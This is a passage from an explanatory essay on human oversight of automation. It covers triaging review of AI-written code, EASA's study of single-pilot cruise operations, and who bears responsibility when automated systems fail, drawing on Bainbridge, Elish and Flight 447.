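Deciding where to look may be the more valuable use. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week, and the number of changes rises from 20 to 40. Splitting the time equally cuts each review from 30 minutes to 15. Giving the ten riskiest changes 30 minutes each leaves ten minutes for each of the others. This works only if the reviewer or the AI can judge the risk correctly before reading closely.

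Light review also makes later takeovers harder. If an AI-written part of the product fails after a year, the person repairing it may find that nobody in the company has read it carefully.

### Can a machine replace the second pilot?

Aviation regulators also have to decide how much a machine can take over from people. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), European rules require two pilots on duty at the controls of every turbojet airliner. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other sleeps. Automation and new procedures would have to make up for the sleeping pilot's absence.

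EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combine its results from earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Three of their reasons concern things a second pilot does with almost no effort.

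The first is noticing that a colleague is unwell. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that the other pilot was incapacitated. A colleague can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or an illogical action, and ask a question. Sensors are not yet as good at this, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. A system that looks for illogical commands is also slow in cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

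A pilot flying alone also has no one to check their decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no solution for the rest.

The third is being ready to take over. Earlier research suggests that people can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiments therefore barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this procedure difficult to follow. Pilots pointed out that a fixed delay was unrealistic in an emergency, particularly if the sleeping pilot was the captain. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

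Although other results were unfavourable, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operation. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part. Airlines may already let one pilot sleep at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, but the proposed rest periods would be much longer, at two to two and a half hours.

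The study did not show that flying with one pilot would be dangerous. Manufacturers had not provided details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. EASA therefore limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It now wants the benefits of new cockpit technology to be proven in flights with two pilots before it considers reducing the crew. Several months before the study's conclusion, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that EASA had postponed its decision on the proposal from 2027 to 2030.

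This order of testing avoids part of Bainbridge's problem, because a second person is still there when the technology fails. But it may make the technology look better than it is, since the second pilot will correct some of its mistakes before they matter. To learn whether the technology could replace that pilot, researchers would need to record how often the pilot caught something the technology missed.

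### Who is responsible

Designers of associate systems gave the pilot final authority partly because the pilot had to answer for what the aircraft did. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how this arrangement can leave an operator to take the blame for an accident they had little control over. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Flight 447 was one of her examples.

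Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than the operator can, and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Employers may still expect the operator to notice the computer's mistakes, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Sellen and Horvitz share Elish's concern about blame. They reply that the clear hierarchy they recommend makes it somebody's duty to consult the best sources and consider the consequences of acting on the machine's advice. This is a good reason to give a person that duty, but a much weaker reason to blame someone who lacked the time or information to carry it out.

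Another reply is that operators often have control earlier. A pilot who authorises automatic flares before a mission cannot stop each release but chose the conditions for it. A developer who approves a change without reading it could have read it first. How much these choices count depends on how free they were. A developer whose manager has doubled the number of changes without adding reviewers may be unable to read them all and still meet the target.

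Investigators can assess such cases by asking whether a competent operator, with the training and displays provided, could have completed the four steps of a takeover: noticing the problem, understanding it, choosing a suitable response and carrying it out in time. The crew of Flight 447 had the means to recover from the stall at first, but their training and the behaviour of the warning made it harder to understand what was happening. The pilots' mistakes contributed to the crash, but so did decisions that the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had made years earlier, and those organisations share responsibility for it.
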